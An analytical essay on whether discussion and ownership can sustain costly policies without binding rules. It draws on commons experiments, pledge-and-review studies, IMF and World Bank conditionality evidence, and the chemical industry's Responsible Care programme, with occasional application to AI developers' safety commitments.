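If all four premises are true, a policy with a near-term cost lasts only when something other than discussion changes the payoffs, such as a penalty, a payment or a rule that also binds competitors.

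Whether the argument works depends on what counts as a gain. If a gain means only money, votes or market share, discussion rarely changes it, but the last premise is false because people sometimes keep costly promises anyway. If it means everything the adopter cares about, including shame and loyalty, the last premise is almost true by definition. But then discussion may well reduce the gain, because people who have given their word feel worse about cheating, and the argument works only if that feeling is too weak to change what they do.

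Let *G* be what the adopter gains materially by breaking a promise, *W* what it loses in shame or goodwill by going back on its word, and *P* the penalty it can expect. It complies when

*W* + *P* ≥ *G*.

If no rule binds the adopter, *P* is zero, and discussion is enough only when *W* is at least as large as *G*. Researchers can't observe *W* directly, but they can raise *G* in a laboratory and measure how many people keep their promises.

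### Whether the adopter can back out

Some policies cannot be undone once they are carried out. A developer that publishes safety test results, for example, cannot make its competitors forget them. Persuasion for such a policy has to last only until the policy is carried out.

But most costly policies need continued compliance. Each time the oil price rises, a government that cut a fuel subsidy has to resist pressure to restore it. A developer has to run a misuse classifier every day and could make it less sensitive without telling anyone.

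Adopters can also evade a rule that formally remains in force. In the 1950s and 1960s, the governments of many developing countries took over forests and water that local people had managed. Ostrom (1998) points out in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* that these governments lacked the money and staff to monitor how people used the resources, so in practice anyone could exploit what legally belonged to the state. The premise that adopters can back out is therefore true of most policies, including many backed by formal rules.

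### Whether a persuaded adopter still gains by breaking its word

A company that learns a safeguard will save it money has no reason to drop the safeguard, unless it gives too much weight to the present. The second premise therefore applies best to policies that mostly benefit others, and not to every costly policy.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) created such a situation with 195 students in Germany in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*. They put the students in groups of five and gave each student 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Each chip a student gave to the group paid every member €0.05. If the group gave 50 chips or fewer, a disaster cost each member €20. Above 50, each further chip lowered the chance of disaster by two percentage points, so a group that gave all 100 was safe.

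Once a group had passed 50, a red chip cost its owner €1 and returned €0.45, of which €0.05 was direct and €0.40 came from the lower risk. The owner therefore lost €0.55, but the five members together received €2.25, a net gain of €1.25 for the group. Each student went home with €24 if everyone gave everything, compared with an expected €14.50 if everyone gave nothing.

The students first proposed targets for their group, and the median proposal became the target. They then made nonbinding pledges of individual contributions before contributing in two stages. On average, pledges fell short of the group's target and contributions fell short of the pledges. The students had answered test questions and played three practice rounds, so confusion about the rules probably doesn't explain much of these shortfalls. Many seem to have wanted the group to succeed while keeping some of their own red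 chips.

Even when nobody reviewed the pledges, students gave 46 per cent of the value of their chips. Pure self-interest would have led them to give nothing, so the material gain from holding back doesn't explain everyone's behaviour.

### What talk achieved in the laboratory

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) by comparing groups that could talk, groups that could punish, and groups that could do both.

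In each round, subjects divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool. The safe investment paid 5 cents a token. The pool could pay more, but its return fell as the group put more into it. If the pool was paying 7 cents, a subject who moved another token into it gained up to 2 cents but lowered the return on everyone else's tokens. Fishermen face a similar choice when one more boat would make money for its owner but leave fewer fish for the others.

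In the easier version of the game, subjects had 10 tokens each and earned 37 per cent of the maximum possible return when they could not talk. After ten rounds, the researchers let them meet face to face before each further round, and their earnings rose to close to 100 per cent. They still made their decisions privately and learned only the group's total, so nobody could identify a cheat. Even so, subjects put more into the pool than agreed in only 19 of 368 decisions, about 5 per cent.

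The temptation was greater when each subject had 25 tokens. Ostrom reports how these groups did under different rules:

| What the groups could do | Share of the maximum return | How often subjects broke agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither talk nor fine** | −3% | No agreements |
| **Talk before every round** | 62% | 13% |
| **Fine one another without talking** | 39%, but fees and fines cancelled the gain | No agreements |
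| **Talk once, then fine** | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | Not reported |
| **Choose their own plan and fines** | 93% | 4% |
| **Offered that choice but failed to agree** | 56% | 42% |

Talk alone did better than fines alone. A subject had to pay between 5 and 20 cents to fine somebody else between 10 and 80 cents, and some subjects who had been fined seem to have taken revenge by fining the people they suspected. Subjects earned slightly more with one conversation followed by fines than with repeated conversations and no fines, even after deducting the cost of the fines.

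Promises explain only part of the effect of talk. Before they could talk, many subjects put more into the pool when its last return had been above 5 cents and less when it had been below, so the group's total rose and fell in cycles. Talking let the groups work out a better plan, which helps even people who feel no duty to keep their word.

The rate of broken agreements is better evidence about promises, because it covers only what happened after a group had settled on a plan. Most subjects kept their word even though they could have cheated anonymously. When the others could tell from the total that someone had cheated, they scolded the unknown culprit, who then tended to return to the agreed amount. So discussion creates some reluctance to cheat, and the third premise is false if the gain includes people's feelings. But the rate of cheating rose from 5 to 13 per cent when the number of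 tokens rose from 10 to 25, as expected if *G* grew faster than *W*.

Later research supports the finding that talking helps people cooperate. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates from earlier experiments and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84 per cent of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, and it was larger in bigger groups. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes newer experiments in which people moved figures around a screen to collect tokens from a shared resource, and communication did better than penalties there too.

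In these laboratory groups, the person who makes a promise is the one later tempted to break it, but a manager who makes a promise may have left the company by the time it becomes expensive, and a successor may feel little shame about dropping it. Governments and companies also have far more money at stake.

### Why public pledges achieved less

Governments and AI developers often publish pledges and invite others to assess them. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a simple form of this review by having students grade each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Some groups graded after the pledges, some halfway through the contributions, and some at the end. Each group saw its members' average grades, which did not affect anyone's earnings.

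The reviews raised targets and pledges more clearly than they raised contributions. Groups that graded early or halfway through did not contribute significantly more or less than groups without grades. Groups that graded at the end gave 19 per cent more on average, which would have lowered the chance of disaster from 84 to 62 per cent. That is a large improvement if it is real, but Barrett and Dannenberg had only about ten groups in each condition. If grading at the end had no effect, a difference this big would still arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

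When the students graded each other before anyone had contributed, they gave better grades to people who had pledged more. When they graded at the end, they tended to mark down people who had pledged a lot, because many of them hadn't delivered. An AI developer that wins praise for a strict safety policy on the day it is published is like a student graded before contributing, since it hasn't yet given up anything to follow the policy.

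These results are compatible with the success of face-to-face talk because the two experiments measured different things. All of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups set targets and made pledges, including the groups without grades, so the experiment tests the effect of adding grades and can't show whether pledges work better than no communication. A number on a screen is also a much weaker form of disapproval than a conversation with angry people, and students who received a bad grade at the end had no later round in which to respond.

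Other experiments have also found that reviews increase what people pledge more easily than what they do. In Koch and Lange's *Making and breaking promises* (2026), people who had to make pledges before knowing how much keeping them would cost pledged cautiously, and a review process led them to pledge more. *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) found that neither pledge-and-review nor starting with easier tasks improved cooperation, and that the easier tasks did not build more trust. *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Goeschl and Soldà, 2024) describes the earlier evidence on pledges as inconclusive.

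A review works differently if it can stop a pledge from taking effect. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) gave each of two players 12 units. Each unit contributed returned 0.75 to each player. A player who contributed alone therefore lost 0.25 per unit, while two players who contributed everything received 18 each. Both players saw the pledges, then voted on them. If both voted yes, the contributions went ahead automatically, and if either voted no, both kept their 12 units.

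Suppose one player pledges all 12 units and the other pledges 6. If both accept, the first gets 13.5 and the second gets 19.5. If the first player votes no, he loses 1.5 and the other loses 7.5. The vote therefore lets a generous player punish a stingy one at little loss to himself, and protects anyone who makes a generous offer.

In this version, the vote made the outcomes more efficient and the improvement lasted for all 20 repetitions, although standard theory predicted that players would pledge either nothing or 2 units each. Contributions usually decline in such games as people willing to cooperate find that others are giving less than they hoped. These pledges were conditional commitments, and nobody could withdraw a contribution once both sides had accepted it. The contrast with the graded pledges suggests that a review has more effect when it can change what each side receives.

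The vote worked less well when players pledged before they learned how much they would get if the deal failed. Players were more lenient about low pledges, apparently because they accepted the uncertainty as an excuse. A lender that waives a missed target because the economy was unpredictable may encourage lower effort in the same way.

### Whether complying has to pay every time

In the reputation calculation for Blue and Green, one breach ended cooperation for ever. In Ostrom's experiments, by contrast, subjects scolded or fined people who broke an agreement, then usually carried on cooperating. Groups that could talk before every round earned 62 per cent of the maximum even though subjects broke their agreements 13 per cent of the time. A policy can therefore last even if complying isn't always in a party's interest, so the final premise is too strong.

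More accurately, breaches must be rare enough for the policy to keep working. How rare depends on the policy. A fishery can survive if a few boats exceed their quotas, but a rule against releasing AI models that help people make weapons could fail because of one release.

Suppose five developers each release four models a year and break a safety promise with 5 per cent of releases, the rate in the easier version of Ostrom's game. The chance of a year without a breach is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. At a rate of 13 per cent, it is about 6 per cent. We can't infer how often developers would break their promises from students playing for small sums, but the calculation shows why a level of honesty that would be impressive in a fishery might be inadequate here.

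### Whether imposed rules weaken willingness

Supporters of ownership also object that if people resent rules that others force on them, a rule could reduce *W* by more than it adds to *P*, making compliance less likely.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested how people respond to being controlled. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could transfer some to another player, the principal, who received two points for each point transferred. The principal could first require a minimum transfer or leave the agent free to choose. Most agents gave less when the principal required a minimum, and many of those who gave less saw the requirement as a sign of distrust.

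The low minimums did the most harm because they discouraged generosity without requiring much. Similarly, a law that requires less than a careful developer already does might lead that developer to do only what the law requires. In a 2012 paper, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner reported repeating the experiment four times with low and medium minimums. They largely confirmed that control made people less willing to give, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the gain from the minimum.

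Falk and Kosfeld's game also leaves out one of the main reasons for a common rule, which is to protect people who comply from those who don't. The agent had no competitor who might exploit a generous transfer. When several people share a dilemma, penalizing others for free riding can make it safer to cooperate. Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, cite research showing that free riding falls sharply when group members can punish one another.

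The way a group adopts a rule may matter as much as what the rule requires. In Ostrom's experiments, groups that chose their own plan and fines did far better than groups that failed to agree. But only four groups agreed and two did not, and all the subjects had already played the game. The groups that agreed may have done better because they contained more cooperative people.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) dealt with this problem in *Institutions and Behavior*. Their subjects played a prisoner's dilemma and then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would turn the game into a coordination game. A computer decided at random whether to follow the vote or make the decision itself. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but whose groups had either chosen it or had it imposed by the computer.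 The fine raised cooperation about 40 per cent more when the group had chosen it.

Field evidence points the same way, though less clearly. Ostrom cites research on more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmers who managed their own systems, which they had built from mud, rock, timber and sticks, grew more than farmers who relied on modern concrete and iron systems run by national agencies. This suggests that people who make their own rules may write better ones or follow them more willingly. It doesn't show that persuasion works better than rules, because many groups that manage shared resources also monitor and punish their members.

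### Who has to be persuaded to adopt the rule

A binding rule is itself a policy with a near-term cost. Somebody has to draft it, agree to it and pay to enforce it, and those it will restrain may fight it. If persuasion can't make people accept costly policies, it is hard to see how it could make them accept a costly rule. A second rule requiring them to adopt the first would raise the same question.

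The objection also applies after a law is adopted, because a legislature can repeal it and a regulator can decline to enforce it. If a policy lasts only when complying benefits people every time, then a rule lasts only when enforcing it benefits the enforcers every time. Taken strictly, the argument against persuasion would also imply that no binding rule can last unless another rule binds its enforcers.

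Ostrom calls this a second-level dilemma. Everyone in a group benefits from a good rule whether or not they helped to design it, so game theory predicts that nobody will design one. It also predicts that nobody will pay to fine a cheat. Yet four of her six groups agreed on rules, and subjects paid a fee to fine others. They did so more often when the fee was low and when the fine was large compared with the fee.

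One reply is that persuasion has to work only once, because people can accept a rule well before it requires any sacrifice. The impatient managers who approved a safeguard in January and cancelled it in June gained 2.5 by cancelling, by their own estimate. An immediate penalty of more than 2.5 for cancelling would have stopped them. In January they had no reason to object to that penalty, because they wanted the safeguard and expected never to incur the penalty.

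A joint rule also gives people a benefit they can't get by complying alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, Blue and Green both do better under a rule that makes them both cooperate. Each therefore has a selfish reason to accept the rule, even though each would also have a selfish reason to break an unenforced agreement.

The two sides still have to pay for enforcement, and each would prefer the other to pay. But suppose an inspector costs each side 0.2 points. A side that refuses to pay saves only 0.2, whereas a side that defects in the original game gains a full point. A sense of obligation worth half a point would be too weak to prevent defection but strong enough to get both sides to pay for the inspector. The regress can stop when the remaining temptation is small enough for ordinary goodwill to overcome it.

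This doesn't always happen. Suppose Blue leads a market and receives 7.5 points without a rule, while Green receives 2.5. If the rule would give each of them 7, Blue loses half a point by accepting it, and understanding the rule better only makes this clearer. Green could offer to pay Blue a full point and still end up far ahead. But like the compensation in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, the payment may need a binding commitment of its own. Ostrom's subjects didn't face this difficulty because they all had the same number of tokens and the same opportunities.

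The wording of the proposal can make agreement easier. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed that countries negotiate one common commitment, such as a uniform carbon price, instead of separate national ones. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) tested this idea in simulated negotiations with Model United Nations associations, and the results supported it. A likely reason is that arguing for a higher common price raises what every other country must do as well, while offering a larger national cut raises only the delegate's own country's costs.

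### The conclusion that survives

The original argument is wrong if it means that discussion can never sustain a costly policy, because laboratory groups sustained one through discussion alone when they met repeatedly and had only a modest temptation to break it. The argument still holds when the adopter would gain more from breaking a promise than they would lose in shame and goodwill, and the policy can't tolerate many breaches. In that case, something besides discussion has to make breaking the promise less attractive.

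If this claim is right, discussion also helps policies that do need rules. The penalty only has to outweigh the temptation that remains after people's reluctance to break their word. When defecting gained a side 13 points and one breach in four was detected, the penalty had to exceed 52 points. If the side would also lose 2 points in self-respect by breaking its word, even undetected, the penalty has to exceed only 44. If an imposed rule destroyed that reluctance, the required penalty would go back up to 52. Discussion before adoption can therefore reduce the penalty a rule needs, provided that the people it binds had a real part in choosing it.

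## What reform programmes show

A government can win public support for a reform but fail to pass it, or pass it and later repeal it. Support, adoption and persistence are separate outcomes, so a study of one may tell us little about the others. Researchers have measured support with surveys and adoption with lenders' records and country reports, but they have less evidence on persistence.

### What changes public support

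Albrizio and colleagues surveyed 12,600 people in six countries. In Mexico, Morocco and South Africa, they asked about letting private companies compete in electricity and telecommunications. In Canada, Italy and the United Kingdom, they asked about measures to help immigrants find work, such as recognising foreign qualifications. They estimated that age, income, education and other circumstances that shape a person's economic self-interest explained 6 per cent of the variation in support for the competition reforms and 11 per cent for the immigration measures. Beliefs and perceptions explained about 80 per cent, and roughly half of that came from what people knew about the policies or expected them to do.

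The 80 per cent figure doesn't show that beliefs cause support, because somebody who dislikes private companies for other reasons may also tell a survey that competition raises prices. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which randomly chosen people read some information before giving their opinion. Support for the competition reforms was 41.4 per cent among people who read nothing and 57.1 per cent among those who read about the current state of the service and the effects of competition in other countries. The difference equals almost half of the share who had opposed the reforms.

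Facts about the current service alone did much less. They raised support for the electricity reform by 4.5 percentage points and had no clear effect for telecommunications. For the immigration measures, evidence about their effects raised support by about 9 points, and an explanation of how those effects come about raised it by 10.5. People apparently need to hear why a remedy would work, not just that there is a problem. The public that Drazen and Isard describe likewise believed that the economy was overheating but still opposed a spending cut.

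These respondents gave their opinions in the same survey that gave them the information, and they heard no opposing arguments. A real government has to compete with unions, companies and opposition parties, some of which will tell people that the reform is harmful. The surveys also measured general public opinion, not whether the people who lose from a reform comply with it.

Survey results can make self-interest look less important than it is. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey, 20 of them work for the state electricity company, and all 20 oppose competition. Half of the other 980 support it. Employment at the company would explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in support because so few people work there, but those 20 may be able to turn off the power. Albrizio and colleagues warn that vested interests can affect a reform whether or not most people agree with it.

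More than half of opponents' objections to the competition reforms were about effects on society, such as whether the poorest households could afford the service, while 22 per cent were personal. Between 50 and 80 per cent of opponents, depending on their objection, said they would change their minds if the government addressed it, for instance by setting up an independent regulator. The promise was hypothetical, so their actual response could differ. Those who remained opposed mostly doubted that the government would keep its word.

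Iran reduced such doubts in 2010. Before phasing out subsidies, the government paid compensation into people's bank accounts but did not let them withdraw it until the reform took effect. People could see the money, so they had more reason to believe they would get it. Fernandez and Rodrik describe how voters reject a good reform when they expect the winners to cancel the compensation. The frozen deposits solved only part of this problem because they did not protect later payments.

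### Whether consultation helps governments carry out reforms

Albrizio and colleagues also studied 670 attempts by governments at reform, which they identified from quarterly country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to record from the reports whether each government had consulted people, offered compensation, met resistance and carried out the reform. The technical annexes to the IMF's *Understanding the Social Acceptability of Structural Reforms* (2024) put the model's accuracy at about 80 per cent in a test against human readers, so the database probably contains a fair number of errors.

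On average, consultation and compensation were associated with an increase of just over 6 percentage points in the chance that a government would carry out a reform. The table breaks this down. A value of 3.5 means that the odds of a given outcome, compared with no reform, were 3.5 times as high when the government used a given strategy.

| Reform | Consultation: carried out despite resistance | Consultation: carried out without resistance | Compensation: carried out despite resistance | Compensation: carried out without resistance |
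|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition in electricity** | 3.5 | No clear link | 3.7 | No clear link |
| **Longer working lives** | 4.3 | No clear link | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| **Work for immigrants** | 2.8 | 1.6 (weak evidence) | 2.2 (weak evidence) | 1.6 (weak evidence) |

Consultation is most clearly linked to reforms that governments carried out while people were still resisting them. If it worked mainly by winning over opponents, it should be linked to reforms that nobody resisted. It may instead win enough other support to outvote the opponents. Governments may also consult because they have already met resistance, or reforms that get further may receive more coverage, which gives the model more chances to find a consultation. Albrizio and colleagues say that their data cannot show cause and effect.

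Compensation is clearly linked with a lack of resistance only for reforms that lengthen working lives. These reforms also have the most obvious personal cost, since people have to wait longer for a pension. An exemption or a guaranteed minimum pension reduces that cost, but a hearing alone does not.

Being in an IMF programme made no clear difference in five of the six comparisons. The comparisons are crude because they count any IMF programme, whether or not the loan depended on the reform in question.

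### Whether a lender can bring about reform

In the 1980s the World Bank began lending large sums for policy changes as well as for roads and dams. Dollar and Svensson (1998), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programs?*, analysed 182 of these adjustment loans. The Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the board, not to the managers who make the loans, judged that 65 of the reform programmes (36 per cent) had failed to meet their objectives.

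Domestic politics helped to predict which reform programmes succeeded. Elected governments ran half of the successful programmes but only 32 per cent of the failed ones, which implies that about 74 per cent of their programmes succeeded, compared with about 57 per cent of those run by other governments. With other factors held constant, Dollar and Svensson estimated that a recently elected government had a 95 per cent chance of success, against about 65 per cent for an authoritarian leader who had been in power for 13 years. Political crises and deep ethnic divisions lowered the chance of success.

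The political variables alone correctly predicted the result for 75 per cent of the loans, while guessing "success" every time would have been right for 64 per cent. Politics matters, but it leaves a good deal unexplained.

The effect of the lender's own work is harder to measure, because the Bank put extra staff on a loan once it was in trouble. Staff spent about 50 per cent more time supervising the loans that failed than the ones that succeeded, but this doesn't mean that supervision caused the failures.

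Dollar and Svensson needed differences in effort that were unrelated to how well a loan was going. The Bank gave more staff time to small countries and poor ones, for example, and its regional departments had different amounts to spend on preparing loans. A country's size, income and region did not predict success once politics was taken into account, so Dollar and Svensson used these characteristics to estimate how much staff time a loan would have received for reasons unrelated to its prospects. They found no relationship between effort, estimated this way, and success. They reached the same conclusion in the final version, Dollar and Svensson (2000).

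This method works only if size, income and region affect success through staff time alone, which nobody can fully check. With 182 loans, the researchers could also have missed a modest benefit. But they also found that the number of conditions and the size of the loan were nearly the same for successes and failures.

They concluded that lenders should look for governments that already want reform rather than try to create them. This is close to Johnson's view that lenders should choose borrowers who own their programmes. These loans don't show that binding commitments fail, though, because most of them barely bound anyone. Lenders paid out almost all of them in full even when the government had not met the conditions. Zambia received four adjustment loans worth $212 million in the 1980s, and the Bank cancelled less than 2 per cent of the money, although its evaluators rated three of the four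 programmes as failures.

Dollar and Svensson also say that their data cannot show whether conditional loans help sincere reformers bind themselves to reform, because every programme they studied had a loan. They would have needed to compare these programmes with similar reforms that governments attempted without loans.

In *The importance of a better design of conditionality for improving implementation*, Mosley, Noorbakhsh and Paloni disagree with Dollar and Svensson and with a 2003 study of IMF programmes by Ivanova and colleagues, which they say reached broadly similar conclusions. Their main objection to Dollar and Svensson is that "success" combines whether a government carried out the reform with whether the reform was suited to reducing poverty and encouraging growth. A government that faithfully carried out a bad programme might therefore count as a failure.

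Mosley and colleagues looked at compliance alone in 35 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Political stability again helped to explain which countries complied, as did national income, economic performance during the programme, world economic conditions and the amount of financial support. They concluded that some countries complied poorly because the programmes were badly designed, a problem lenders can address. Their results are fragile because the sample is small, and they advise caution themselves. Dollar and Svensson found no link between loan size and success, so the two studies conflict on that point.

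Measured compliance depends heavily on how researchers count it. World Bank figures for the 1980s show that African governments fully carried out 73 per cent of their loan conditions, yet the Bank's later assessment rated about 40 per cent of the countries as very poor compliers. The later assessment was based on whether reform had really taken place, so governments scored lower if they met the easy conditions and neglected the important ones, or if they soon reversed a reform. Mosley and colleagues heard the expression "Christmas-lights conditionality" for loans with many conditions that are easy to meet or already met. Both a lender that wants to keep lending and its borrower have a reason to agree to such conditions.

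None of these researchers measured ownership directly. Mosley and colleagues left it out partly because they had no data and partly because they doubted that the concept was of much practical use. Drazen and Isard acknowledge a similar suspicion among critics, who think lenders promote public discussion because it is "politically correct". Elections and political stability do help to predict success, but they are better indicators of a government's political ability than of its willingness. The IMF's definition of ownership therefore leaves out political ability, the part with the best evidence.

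### Whether reforms outlast the conditions

In 1993 an IMF loan required Uganda to remove 65,000 people from its civil service. The government fell 25,000 short, so the next year the IMF turned the target into a performance criterion, its strictest kind of condition, and raised the total to 150,000. Uganda met the new target, and the IMF then dropped the condition and asked only for restraint. Between 1995 and 1996, Uganda's spending on public pay rose by 37 per cent.

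The pattern is broader than Uganda. Almost every IMF loan between 1980 and 2014 limited a government's overall budget, but only about a quarter specifically limited public jobs or pay. A government with only an overall limit can protect its civil servants and find the money elsewhere. In the early 1990s, Egypt met its deficit target partly by raising energy prices and customs duties, while it increased spending on public pay by 12 per cent. Tanzania's 1996 to 1999 programme limited public employment or pay every year, and the civil service shrank by 8 per cent.

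The variation makes it possible to compare a country in years with a public-sector condition and in years without one, while it was borrowing from the IMF throughout. Let *y* be public pay as a share of national income, and let *x* be 1 in a year with such a condition and 0 otherwise. The change in pay in year *t* is then

Δ*y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + γΔ*x*ₜ + λ*x*ₜ₋₁ + country and year effects + error.

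Here γ is the immediate effect of adding a condition, and the lasting effect is λ divided by −β₁. Suppose γ is −0.5, β₁ is −0.4 and λ is 0. Pay falls by 0.5 per cent of national income in the first year, but the cut then fades, leaving pay 0.3 below its old level in the second year and 0.18 below in the third. If λ were −0.2 instead, pay would stay 0.5 below its old level.

The actual estimates resemble the first case. Adding a condition was associated with an immediate cut in public pay, even after controlling for growth, income and democracy, but none of the estimates of the lasting effect was distinguishable from zero. These results don't prove that governments reversed every cut, or distinguish cuts that faded while the condition still applied from cuts that governments undid after it ended. Uganda and Bolivia both fit the second description. The IMF imposed a condition on Bolivia from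 1996 to 1999. Spending on public employees fell by 3.2 per cent after the condition began, but by 2002 public pay had nearly returned to its earlier level.

Governments that already wanted to cut pay may have asked for the condition so that they could blame the IMF, in which case it did not cause the cuts. But left-leaning governments, which are usually less keen on such cuts, received 56 per cent of the loans with these conditions. This counts against that explanation, although ideology is only a rough guide to what a finance minister privately wants.

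The conditions therefore seem to have made governments adopt reforms they would not otherwise have adopted, without making them want to keep those reforms. Lenders who want a reform to last would have to either keep the condition in place for as long as the government is tempted to reverse the reform, or use that time to build support for it. However, a government that reverses a cut may be correcting a mistake. People in Estonia, for example, blamed cuts in public employment for longer waits for medical care.

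The IMF annexes report that governments were more likely to reverse an electricity or pension reform within five years if people had resisted it at the start. One explanation is that opponents who fail to stop a reform keep opposing it. Another is that harsher reforms provoke more resistance and also do more damage, which would make later governments want to undo them even if the original opponents had stopped objecting.

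Albrizio and colleagues looked more closely at 11 reforms of employment law. Denmark's reform followed regular negotiations between the government, unions and employers, and it lasted. Bolivia and Georgia pushed through several large reforms at once, and later governments reversed some of them, including the changes to employment law. But Bolivia's employment law changes lasted from 1985 to 2006. Most people who adopt a costly policy would be satisfied with 21 years, so this seems to be weak evidence that reform without broad agreement doesn't last.

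### Four countries

Senegal spent at least 20 years in IMF programmes between 1971 and 2000, according to *Prolonged Use of IMF Loans* by Goldsbrough, Barnes and colleagues. The government missed World Bank reforms in the 1980s and struggled to reorganise the groundnut industry, which most rural people relied on for income. The IMF's evaluators thought that too little public discussion had contributed to confusion over the reforms. But the case does not show that firm rules fail either, since Senegal kept receiving programmes despite the missed reforms.

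Morocco stopped relying on IMF loans, and the evaluators gave some of the credit to its government's openness. They concluded more generally that the number and structure of conditions mattered much less than a country's underlying commitment to the main reforms. But the evaluation was not well suited to testing that conclusion. According to the IMF, it had three main case studies of countries that had stayed in programmes for a long time, and two more limited ones of countries that had left, Morocco and Jamaica. The evaluators already knew how each case had turned out, and with so few countries they could not rule out many other explanations.

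Jamaica's home-grown programme is the clearest case of a government acting without a lender's conditions. Its tight budget imposed a real near-term cost. But the government refused the devaluation the IMF wanted, and it guaranteed bank deposits and other liabilities instead of adopting the IMF's plan for the financial sector. The government may have found its own programme easier to support partly because the programme avoided or postponed some of the most painful steps. Jamaica therefore shows that a government can own a demanding programme without outside money, but not that it would have owned the programme the IMF proposed.

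Bulgaria combined discussion with a rule that was much harder to escape. Its earlier stabilisation programmes had failed, and by late 1996 it had a banking crisis and mass protests. In November, according to the IMF (1999), one of its missions began discussing a currency board with all the political parties, the trade unions, foreign donors, journalists and academics. Supporters argued that the central bank had been lending lavishly to other banks and that a currency board would take away its power to do so. According to another IMF (1999) account, many people had seen so many promises fail that they thought only a visible system of rules would be believable.

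Bulgaria's annual inflation then rose from almost 500 per cent in January 1997 to more than 2,000 per cent in March. On 17 March, the caretaker government signed a memorandum with the IMF that committed it to the currency board, according to *March 17, 1997*, from the Bulgarian news agency BTA. The IMF's *Bulgaria* (2001) reports that the board still had broad political and public support in April 2001, four years after the election that followed the memorandum. Bulgaria kept the board until it adopted the euro on 1 January 2026.

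It is hard to say how much of this was due to the parties' talks, because the rule, unlike a subsidy cut, also brought benefits quickly. Inflation had already destroyed much of the value of wages and pensions, so for many people the worst losses came before the reform, and ending the inflation brought relief. By 2001 interest rates were low and stable, and abandoning the board would have put that at risk.

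A currency board can also fail. Bulgarian supporters had cited Argentina among the countries where the system worked, but Argentina abandoned its board in January 2002 during a severe economic crisis. The IMF had warned at the outset that Bulgaria's board would need consistently cautious budgets and vigilant bank supervision. The board prevented the central bank from printing money to cover a deficit, but the government still had to persuade parliament each year to pass a budget the country could afford.

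## Industry pledges that failed and binding laws that were repealed

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. If one company paid for safer and cleaner production, competitors that spent nothing would therefore share any improvement in the industry's reputation.

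American chemical companies tried to solve this problem with a joint pledge. In 1989 their trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices.

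Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Antitrust law restricted the penalties that competitors could impose on each other, and one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied it, the association had not expelled any member for breaking the codes.

### Whether members polluted less

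King and Lenox compared members with non-members using public records of toxic releases from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size making a given product, and counted a plant as dirty for its type if it released more.

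Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members when the programme began, as one would expect if some joined to improve their image. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could point to real progress even though the programme may have contributed nothing to it.

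Members may have improved more slowly because they had older equipment or more difficult products, rather than because they had joined. King and Lenox tried to allow for this by comparing each company before and after it joined or left, and the difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But this method relies only on companies that joined or left, and few did. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

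A simple comparison could also be biased in the programme's favour if the companies that joined were already planning to cut their pollution. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the programme's effect from companies' reasons for joining. They used the fact that a company joins as a whole, while each of its plants has its own pollution record.

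*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, explains the method with the example of Dow Chemical. If local regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, meeting the programme's codes becomes cheaper for Dow, so it is more likely to be a member. The New Jersey rules do not directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. Researchers can therefore use pressure on a company's other plants to predict whether it joins, then check whether predicted membership is associated with more or less pollution at the plant they are studying.

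The data covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase cancelled between three and four years of progress.

The exact figure is doubtful. The method fails if Dow's engineers learn something in New Jersey that makes it cheaper to clean up the plant in Louisiana. The earlier version also gave a milder result, with no average reduction in pollution per employee and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in some calculations. But none of these analyses found that members on average polluted less because of the programme.

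The programme may, however, have reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When members were matched with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66, or roughly 15 per cent of the same starting rate.

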